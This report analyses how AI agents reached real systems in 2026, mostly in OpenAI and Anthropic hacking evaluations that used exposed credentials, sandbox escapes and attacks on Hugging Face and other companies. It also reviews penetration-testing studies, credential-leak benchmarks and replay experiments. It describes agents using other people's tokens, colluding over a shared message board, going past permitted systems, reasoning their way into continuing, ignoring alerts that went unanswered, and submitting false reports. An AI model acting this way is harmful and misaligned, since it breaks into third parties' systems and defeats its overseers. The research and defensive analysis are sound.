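In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

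OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens before the July break-in. On May 13, an agent in a training run was looking for a missing file and used a token that its owner had exposed on the internet. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the break-in.

On July 10, an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials where other agents could use them. These 14 aren't comparable to GitGuardian's finding that roughly 10% of stray secrets work, because an agent that tries many tokens has reason to share only the useful ones.

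Users of services other than Hugging Face had also exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) reports that agents entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, plus a few more in other tests. The agents used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to those services.

The exposed user credentials let the agents do what those users could do, such as publish a dataset. To go further, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws that gave them access to the servers that process datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which lists secrets and tokens in a server's environment variables among what the agents obtained.

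In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also lists credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal chat. One secret, for a tool that manages access to the clusters, let an agent list about 54 destinations.

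Better credential hygiene would probably have done more to limit this incident than to prevent it. Without the exposed user tokens, the agents might have opened their own account, as Mythos 5 eventually did at PyPI. The software flaw would still have let them onto a server. But if that server had held only short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, the agents could have done much less with them.

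One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents provides some evidence for this. It exploited the same flaw on a different server and took that server's temporary credentials. These let it read information about the server and the program running there, but Hugging Face's system denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets. The same flaw therefore gave agents very different amounts of access, depending on the credentials they could get.

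This fits Verizon's data, where attackers often use credentials only after getting in another way. A secret scan alone couldn't have predicted how far the agents would get, because it could have found the secrets on Hugging Face's servers but not the unknown flaw that gave the agents access to them.

The agents used only a small part of the access they had. According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. They also read some operational records about search queries. The stolen data understates how much they could have accessed, because they were looking for little besides the solutions.

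### Credentials in the testers' own environments

OpenAI's test environment had some of the same weaknesses. Its agents downloaded software packages from Artifactory, a package server inside the company, and many of them shared a credential by design. This credential also let them write to the server, so agents in separate tests used it to leave each other messages, without needing to exploit a flaw. The write permission looks excessive, since an agent that only downloads packages presumably doesn't need it.

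In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after the server went down. Sharing the credential had made it more useful to the agents, and harder to withdraw because many tests depended on it. CISA found a similar problem in the organization where many workstations had the same administrator password.

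A break-in can leave behind new exposed secrets that still work after the original vulnerability is fixed. On July 19, agents in another test found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used it to become administrators again, then reached tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets manager and for the platform that builds the software for its test environment. OpenAI says this didn't contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

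Irregular's environment also contained at least one credential that worked outside the simulation. Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions, using credentials it found during its task. A designer who had tried every planted credential from inside the environment and checked where each one led might have noticed this before the test began.

Even organizations that specialize in testing AI have lapses like these. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates advanced models, reports that human attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

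These are all young organizations that change their systems often, so their credential hygiene could be worse than a typical company's. But they also employ many people who know what an agent can do with a stray key. There are too few of these organizations to tell which factor matters more.

### Which owners noticed

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest of these incidents was in April, so an agent had access to at least one organization's systems about three months before Anthropic told the owner. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

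While attacking the company, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. These names might have alerted someone who read the company's list of users, because "ctf" is short for "capture the flag", a type of hacking exercise. The attack that Anthropic studied most closely ended when the company's server stopped responding, which could have been a defence or a crash.

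PyPI's automated security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but the package had already collected the credentials that Mythos 5 used.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was helping to sort the company's security alerts, and several related signals revealed the break-in. The company replaced the affected credentials and announced the incident on July 16, before anybody knew that the agents were OpenAI's. But the agents had been spreading through its clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't always happen before.

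OpenAI received several warnings about its own environment. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. A second alert on July 5 led staff to discover that agents had taken over the package server. They fixed the problems they knew about and resumed the cyber tests on July 7, the day before agents began the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to that break-in until July 20, after another alert.

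An alert therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agent in time. AISI's test ranges have no active defenders. Such a range would have been a fairly accurate copy of the two organizations that hadn't noticed anything, but a copy of Hugging Face would have lacked the people who eventually ended the attack.

We can't tell from these cases how often companies fail to notice an agent, because Anthropic's list only includes cases where an agent gained unauthorized access. If a company had blocked an agent at the first suspicious login, the case wouldn't be on the list. We also don't know whether the owners of the exposed Hugging Face tokens noticed that somebody was using their accounts.

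### Why seven runs in 141,000 isn't a rate

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Dividing the seven runs by this number, which gives about one in 20,000, does not show how often an agent breaks into a real system, even in the tests.

Only six of the seven runs were among the 141,006, a rate of one in 23,500. The seventh, with the early version of Opus 4.6, was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because the models behaved better.

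A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model could have reached a real system. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed the models could have had internet access, but not all of them necessarily did. The rate can't be calculated without knowing how many could have reached a real system. Six runs would be 0.6% if that number were 1,000, or 6% if it were only 100.

The seven runs also weren't independent. Four were attempts at the same exercise and led to the same real company because of one unlucky choice of name. With a different name, there might have been only three runs to report. All four incidents also came from one partner's environment, so a single correct setting could have prevented them all without any change in the models or in the companies they attacked.

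In an initial scan of its own tests, METR found no evidence that agents had hacked external organizations. This is mildly reassuring about METR's test environments, but if the agents had no route to external systems, the result is not evidence of how secure those systems are.

### What is different about a deployed agent

Even a correct rate for these tests wouldn't apply to an agent that repairs builds, because the tests raised at least two of the factors in the formula P = f × v × s × w. The models were told to break into something, so they searched much harder for secrets than an ordinary task would require, which raises *f*. They also had good reason to think that using a password was part of the exercise, which raises *w*. The models' reasoning about whether their targets were real also affects how much of this behaviour would carry over to other tasks.

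The models also ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic later checked the transcripts of its first three incidents and found that its cyberattack filters would have blocked all of them. This is weak evidence of how the filters would handle an office agent, because they reacted early to instructions that described a hacking exercise. A request to fix a build wouldn't trigger them in the same way.

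Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews individual actions, is a better comparison. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the last figure is so low because the actions looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that held in ordinary use, *w* would be far lower than in the incident, but agents with the same access and tools would have the same reach.

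Some of the agents could also choose among many targets. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 before it got into one. Suppose only one target in 2,000 is open to a basic attack, independently of the others. An agent that can try 9,000 targets has a 99% chance of finding at least one that is open, while an agent that can try only one has a 0.05% chance. The research model's success is therefore compatible with very good security almost everywhere.

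The one-in-9,000 figure also doesn't measure the share of organizations with weak security, because scanning a target is much less thorough than attacking it, and some of the addresses may have had nothing behind them. In a correction to its September report, Anthropic says that the model tried to get into several neighbouring systems and succeeded with one. That success rate is much higher than one in 9,000, but neither figure came from a random sample.

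The number of agents also mattered at Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's count of roughly 700 agents that attacked the company directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Once one agent found a working credential, the others could use it without searching. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular secret, the chance that at least one would find it is 99.9%, compared with 1% at a company with one agent on one laptop.

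Impossible tasks probably made the agents' behavior worse. OpenAI's tests used 898 ExploitGym tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. At least three of Anthropic's four incidents also began after a model had failed to solve its task or lost contact with its target. Ordinary agents get stuck as well, for example when a package server rejects their login. Their rate of credential misuse would be more useful as a share of the tasks on which they got stuck than as a share of all their tasks.

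Most of these differences suggest that the incidents exaggerate the risk from a deployed agent, but where the agent starts suggests the opposite. The models in Anthropic's tests reached the companies from the public internet and saw only what those companies had exposed to everyone. A deployed agent starts inside the organization, with an account and often with access to internal code, where secrets seem to be more common than in public code. If the key it needs is in a file it can already read, it may never need to scan 9,000 targets.

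## Authorized tests on live networks and against defenders

In an authorized test, the owner of a network agrees to the attack, and researchers can record an AI agent's failures as well as its successes. They can't learn how often agents fail from the accidental break-ins of 2026. Researchers have published few authorized tests with AI agents, and the best documented one took place at a university.

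### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents attacked the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks contain about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separate sections of a network). Participants received an account with student permissions, and the researchers scored up to ten hours of work.

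The researchers also built an agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate step tries to reproduce each flaw before the system reports it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The mixed version came second overall, behind one of the professionals, on a score that combined each flaw's severity with its technical difficulty. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current agent would probably find more.

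Lin and colleagues list every report, so readers can count the hygiene faults: default passwords, and services or folders open to unauthorized people.

| Version of ARTEMIS | Reports | Valid reports | Valid reports of hygiene faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 3 |

Ten of the 15 valid findings were hygiene faults, and they accounted for 71% of ARTEMIS's severity points. For example, both versions of ARTEMIS got into equipment for managing servers remotely because it still had the manufacturer's password. The professionals found similar faults, and eight of the ten professionals discovered a Windows machine that anyone on the network could control without a password. These faults remained even though the university scans for weaknesses every month and sets deadlines for repairs.

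Most of the findings were misconfigurations rather than stray secrets. Going by the titles, none of ARTEMIS's valid findings was a password left in a file, and only one professional reported a password in a public shared folder. This is consistent with GitGuardian's counts, because a student account probably gives little access to the internal code and chat where scanners find many secrets.

ARTEMIS also submitted one duplicate report and six false ones. In each false report, it said that a password worked or that something was open. In one type of error, it tried a default password, received a web response that normally means success, and didn't notice that the page was the login form again. Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was false and one was a duplicate. A company that trusted an agent's own reports could overestimate how many of its passwords an intruder could use.

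The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. The test therefore showed how ARTEMIS handled the network's real passwords and settings without its usual defences. ARTEMIS also tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals were more likely to use the flaw to get further into the network. This makes the study better evidence of how an agent gets into a network than of how far it can go once inside.

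AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives better evidence of how far an agent can reach because the agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to AISI's platform. It found a five-step misconfiguration that led to other users' data, and one model found the route for less than £150. The test ran on a staging copy of the platform, which held no real data but had the same defences as the live system. A basic alert system detected none of the activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

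AISI also asked models to find flaws by reading only the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise, partly because other parts of the system already blocked some of the supposed attacks. An estimate of an agent's reach based only on code and settings could be too high for the same reason.

### Scoring when nobody knows all the flaws

The ten professionals found 49 different flaws at the university, most of which only one or two people noticed. More testers would almost certainly have found more, so there is no complete list to score an agent against.

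Laboratory benchmarks avoid this problem by setting a single goal, such as finding a hidden flag. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards something much narrower than real penetration testing, where an agent has to explore and decide what is worth pursuing. One of their targets came from a capture-the-flag benchmark and had one flag, but security researchers identified 20 flaws in it, so an agent could report most of them and still score zero if it missed the flag.

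They propose scoring each reported flaw instead:

1. Experts list the flaws they know about.
2. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the list and marks every plausible match.
3. An algorithm pairs reports with flaws so that each flaw counts only once, even if the agent reports it several times.
4. Experts periodically review the reports that matched nothing, add any real flaws to the list, and recalculate the scores.

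The results give two main measures:

precision = valid reports / all reports

recall = listed flaws found / all listed flaws

On a live network, researchers can measure precision by checking each report, as Lin and colleagues did. Recall depends on how complete the list of known flaws is, so an agent's recall can fall when somebody else finds a new one.

Conde and colleagues also combine the findings of several runs. They tested three targets with 108 listed flaws, and no agent found them all in one run. Combining three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the recall of Strix, an open-source testing tool, although Strix carried no information from one run to the next. PentAGI, another open-source tool, used the same model but accumulated so many false reports that its combined score, on a measure that favours precision, was below its single-run average. The combined result is usually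 more relevant to reach, because a company that runs an agent thousands of times is exposed to whatever any of those runs might find.

Despite the paper's title, the three targets are practice applications with deliberate flaws. Most of the authors work for Ethiack, a security company. The method is a good way to score tests on realistic targets, but it doesn't yet measure whether an agent avoids destructive actions, and it hasn't shown how agents perform on such targets.

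### The case that clean sandboxes overstate reach

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), adding defending agents lowered attacking agents' success rates from 41%–100% to 0%–55%. In one scenario with 15 machines, the defender kept the attacker from holding any of them. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials.

Models also seem to be improving faster at attacking than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that agents could alter their attacks to get past defences on individual machines but still left warning signs. Tests on an undefended range would measure only the improvement in attacking.

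Defenders make more difference in long attacks than in short ones. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each step. Even if the agent made no mistakes, it would complete a 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's range The Last Ones, only 19% of the time (0.95³²). An agent that finds a colleague's token and uses it to fix a build needs about two steps, so it would succeed 90% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because logging in with a valid token looks much like ordinary work. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the data in nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene.

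Account lockouts have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has found ten old passwords for one account, one of which still works, and the company locks the account after five wrong attempts. If the agent tries the passwords in random order, it has a 50% chance of getting in. In a sandbox that never locks accounts, it is certain to succeed. Multifactor login can also make a found password useless, but it usually doesn't protect API keys or sessions already logged in, which are often what an agent finds on a developer's laptop.

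Credentials can also expire while an agent is working. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies. The review traced most failures to move between machines to an outdated picture of the network, including credentials and routes that no longer matched it. A range where nothing changes during the test makes this mistake less likely.

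Real networks also contain irrelevant data, and there may be no way through them. Test results conflict on how well AI agents handle these conditions. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes an open-ended test in which 40 human testers and one autonomous agent each had eight hours on identical copies of a network. The agent, which ran on a general-purpose coding tool, didn't get a foothold on any internal machine. But Zero Energy, AISI's network without a planted route, didn't stop OpenAI's two newest models.

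Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching in the Zero Energy case, so the result doesn't weaken the argument about defenders. AISI has written that ranges without defences will no longer be hard enough to tell the most capable models apart, and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time response.

### An autonomous attacker against commercial security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It reports suspicious behaviour to the security team and can block some of it automatically. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested EDR software against NodeZero, an automated attacker. Their lab had eight machines, most of them running Windows, and used Microsoft Defender XDR for EDR. Both authors work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero.

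They ran 20 attacks over nine days to try out a method for evaluating AI agents that adjust the defences, using two such agents as a sample. The difficulties they met in doing so are also useful for designing other realistic tests.

In early trials, Microsoft's software restricted user accounts, cut machines off from the network and stopped NodeZero from stealing credentials. Several runs in a row produced almost no results because alerts from previous attacks had accumulated and raised the machines' risk ratings. The researchers then began clearing the alerts between runs. This makes runs easier to compare, but it can also make the defence too weak, because nobody clears a company's alerts halfway through a real attack. Few companies face the same attacker 20 times in nine days, so leaving the alerts in place can make the defence too strong.

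In the first and last attacks of each trial, the software detected 86% to 100% of the recorded events but prevented only 0% to 15%. A test that ignores detection therefore overstates what an agent could do in a company with an attentive security team. Ending the test at the first detection probably understates what the agent could do, because an alert may easily go unread. Prinos and Brush cite a study in which security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from real attacks.

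It was also hard to tell which part of the defence had worked. The rules the defending agents chose produced only about 1% of the blocks, and an automatic component built by Microsoft produced the rest. That component restricted essentially one account, the one NodeZero used for its first foothold, and did not restrict the other accounts NodeZero used. The outcome might have been quite different if NodeZero had started from another account.

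A rule meant to stop programs from stealing credentials from a computer's memory fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts. Ordinary Windows processes triggered most of the alerts, and none came within a minute of a matching attack, so the 15% ratio of alerts to attempts is not a reliable success rate. The logs can also omit real blocks, because the software reports repeated events from the same process only once an hour.

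The defence also changed during the study. On May 18, Microsoft's automatic component made 111 blocks during an attack. Two days later, with the same settings, it made 991. Accumulated alerts may have caused some of this increase, because the numbers were much lower after the researchers began a full cleanup. Either way, a single measurement at the start wouldn't have been a reliable baseline. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the automatic component's blocks separately and varying its settings as part of the experiment.

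Their lab had no real users, and they switched off Microsoft's cloud-based protection because it changes on its own. A normal installation might therefore stop more attacks than theirs did.

### The missing comparison between laboratory and live network

No published study appears to have given the same agent the same task in a laboratory and on a live network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) used a simulated network with simulated users, so the 2026 paper of the same title can mislead when it describes a prototype for attacking "live enterprise networks". The simulated network was an earlier version of the practice lab that Prinos and Brush extended.

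The university study comes closest, because some of its agents also have scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks:

| Agent and model | Cybench tasks solved | Valid reports at the university | Total score at the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 | 23.6 |

With the same model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent were almost tied in the laboratory, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the university's live network, probably partly because CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. The two CyAgent versions also ranked in the opposite order on the live network, but each ran only once there, so that could easily be chance.

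The contrast is even larger for the system Incalmo, which, according to Markovic, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments. At the university, it stalled while still scanning the network and reported nothing. But Lin and colleagues could give Incalmo only a list of targets, without the instructions that most other agents received, and they blame its rigid plan for the failure. The tasks also differed, so the contrast doesn't show that the live network's disorder or size caused the failure.

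Without a matched comparison between cyber ranges and real networks, a range score can't be converted into a probability of success in a company. If an agent completes 60% of a range, its success rate on a real network could be higher or lower, and no study supports lowering the score by a standard amount. We also can't say how much of any difference comes from defenders, expired secrets or irrelevant data. An agent that fails in a difficult range might still succeed in a company with a default password on an important server.

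Security companies may already have some of the missing data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% of the companies offering threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers, use AI for more than experiments, although with limited autonomy. These companies would presumably need their clients' consent to publish the data.

A more direct approach would be to build runnable replicas of live environments, which Lin and colleagues propose as future work. Researchers could then run the same agent on a live network and its replica. They could also remove the default passwords from the replica and repeat the test to see how much of the agent's success had depended on them.

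## Whether agents use credentials they were not given

Penetration tests measure an agent's reach, so evidence about its willingness has to come from other experiments.

### Reading, repeating and using a secret

An agent can read a secret by accident, repeat it in its output, use it as its owner intended, or use it beyond what anyone authorized. Tests often count these acts together, although some are much more serious than others. Suppose an agent attempts the failing build 100 times. In 60 runs it opens a file that contains the colleague's token. It quotes the token in its report in 20 of those runs and logs in with it in 6. A test that counts any contact with a secret as a failure gives a failure rate of 60%. The agent's willingness, w = u/n, is the 6 runs in which it used the token divided by the 60 in which it found it, or 10%.

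Reading a secret is often unavoidable. If a configuration file has the package server's address on one line and the token on the next, the agent can't look up the address without seeing the token. An agent that searches every file for the word "login" is harder to judge, because this is a sensible way to find which account the build uses and also a quick way to collect passwords.

An agent that finds the colleague's token in an old file should probably warn somebody. But if it quotes the token in the warning, it copies a working secret into a transcript that many people may be able to read. The file name and line number would normally be enough.

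Using a secret can be part of an agent's task even if nobody gave the agent that secret. Suppose one step in the repository's setup guide for new developers is to take a shared token from a settings file. The developer who assigned the task never mentioned the guide, but the team would probably be happy for the agent to follow it. The login itself would look the same as one made with a token the agent found by chance.

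An agent can also exceed its permission with a credential it was given. A developer might give it a token for downloading packages without realizing that the token can also publish them. If the agent publishes a corrected package to get the build working, it has done what the developer asked, but in a way the developer never approved.

In the last two examples, the right answer depends on what the credential's owner would have allowed. A test designer therefore has to decide in advance who may use each credential, and for what.

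### Leaks during ordinary office work

Baek and colleagues at the Singapore and Korean institutes sorted the failures in their 12 office tasks, which involve no attacker, into five types:

- not recognizing that data such as a password is sensitive
- sending information to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit rule about handling data
- retrieving or sharing more than the task needs
- going into systems or records outside the task

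The last type comes closest to unauthorized use of a credential, but it also covers an agent that merely opens a record it didn't need.

Each task has between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key. A language model checks them against the agent's actions, including the text of the emails it sent. Checking actions matters because the researchers found cases where an agent's account didn't match what it had done.

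The researchers also dealt with a problem that affects any measure of willingness. An agent that gives up before writing an email can't leak anything in it, so it would look safe for the wrong reason. The same problem arises when n = 0 in a clean sandbox. When an agent never reaches the step a criterion tests, the researchers mark that criterion as not applicable, leave it out of the safety score, and record how often this happens.

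None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but looked at data they didn't need or sent data to someone who shouldn't have it. This is good evidence that agents mishandle secrets even without malicious instructions.

### Sending credentials to the wrong website

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents give login details to phishing sites, which imitate real services to steal passwords. The user had supplied these credentials, so the benchmark does not test whether agents use credentials they find.

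The benchmark has three sets of scenarios. In the first set, of 512 scenarios, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in. In the second, of 256, the agent has the details of all the user's accounts and sorts an inbox, with no request to log in anywhere. Half of the scenarios in each of these two sets involve a phishing site and half a legitimate one. The third set, of 1,024, mainly tests whether an agent that receives a phishing link can find the real site and log in there instead.

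The table shows results for six of the seven models. "Leak" means the agent submitted account information to a phishing site, and "no action" means it submitted nothing to a legitimate site.

| Model | Leak, asked to log in | No action, asked to log in | Leak, sorting inbox | No action, sorting inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
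| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of the phishing cases when the user asked it to log in.

These rates depend partly on what counts as phishing. One of the eight types of deception is a page at the correct address but without encryption. Sending a password over an unencrypted connection is a mistake, but a different one from sending it to a stranger's website. Opus 4.8 submitted credentials in 90.6% of these cases, and excluding them would lower its leak rate when asked to log in from 31% to about 23%.

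The inbox results are more relevant to unauthorized use. Ahmed and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent does not log in to a legitimate site, because the message described something that needed attention. But the user had asked the agent only to sort the inbox. GPT-5-mini submitted account details in 56% of these legitimate cases and Opus 4.8 in 12%. Some users would be grateful, but others would say the agent had used a credential beyond the task.

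The wording of the request made a large difference. When it was worded cautiously, the five commercial models submitted login details in at most 4.2% of the legitimate inbox cases. This suggests that a company can reduce unwanted logins by adding a sentence to its instructions, but it would also lose many logins it wanted.

A low leak rate can also mean that an agent hardly does anything. In the 672 scenarios where the agent could have found the real site, Opus 4.8 never leaked anything, but it never logged in to the real site either. The best model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 27.7% of them. A test of stray credentials should therefore include some that the agent is allowed to use. Otherwise an agent that avoids all credentials gets the same score as one that can tell which ones it may use.

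### Using access from outside a weakened sandbox

In November 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of unauthorized use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

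The figures combine credentials with files, and opening a file outside the sandbox is usually less serious than logging in with somebody's token. The rate for credentials alone is at most 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, and may be much lower. But the percentages are shares of all scenarios, so they may understate how often a model uses the outside access it finds. If Mythos 5.2 found such access in only half of the scenarios, it used it in about 6% of those.

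Models had already behaved similarly in sandboxes with unintentional weaknesses. In August, Anthropic reported that models had used various misconfigurations in its own test environments, though none of this compromised a system outside the sandbox.

### Rerunning the summer's incidents as simulations

Anthropic also built simulations based on the break-ins of 2026. In one, the model received a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into somebody else's system. Another simulation used ordinary coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

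| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both simulations, but in Anthropic's figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox during coding tasks, but it caused severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. How willing a model is to do these things seems to depend heavily on the kind of task, and the coding result better predicts what an agent would do with a failing build.

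Neither column gives a rate for real use, because an AI system acting as auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often deployed agents receive impossible tasks or unclear permissions.

A simplified version of the Hugging Face incident tested more specifically whether models would use a stolen credential. To get the flag, a model had to make the simulated platform leak a service token and then use it to read a private dataset. None of the eight models in the table attacked the platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. All of them had the same opportunity, so the difference must come from training.

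### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. Somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models repeatedly wrote that everything they saw was a simulation. Anthropic noted at the time, however, that the models had their normal safety training.

In September, the company concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

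The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5, which published the malicious package. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of it as real.

Researchers then replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. With these clues, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

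Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized that it was attacking a real company and assumed that it had permission. The researchers replayed part of its attack with different additions:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
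| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When the company's system carried the notice, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. This model's behavior therefore depended mainly on whether it knew who had authorized what. A stray token in a configuration file carries no such notice, so an agent that behaves the same way might assume it may use any token it can read.

Reminders also wore off quickly. When researchers told Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A rule given at the start of a long task may have much less effect by the time the agent finds a password.

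Giving the model an easy way to give up worked better. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript with an added instruction that it could end the task without a penalty if the environment was broken. The model always gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Companies could probably reduce misuse of credentials by accepting "I can't log in" as a result.

The revised explanation seems better supported than the original because the researchers changed the evidence and watched what the models did. But the researchers mostly replayed parts of a few transcripts that already contained bad behaviour, which may have made further bad behaviour more likely. Attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that the models doubted their own statements. The original explanation also remains partly true, since the incidents still depended on the faulty setup.

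Anthropic did not trace Mythos 5's unusual behaviour to a single cause in training, but it regrets leaving out some exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It had excluded them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now thinks their absence probably contributed to the behaviour.

### Data behind a token or a fee

In September, Anthropic wrote that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some involving US government websites. In one category, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

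Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. The cases therefore show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

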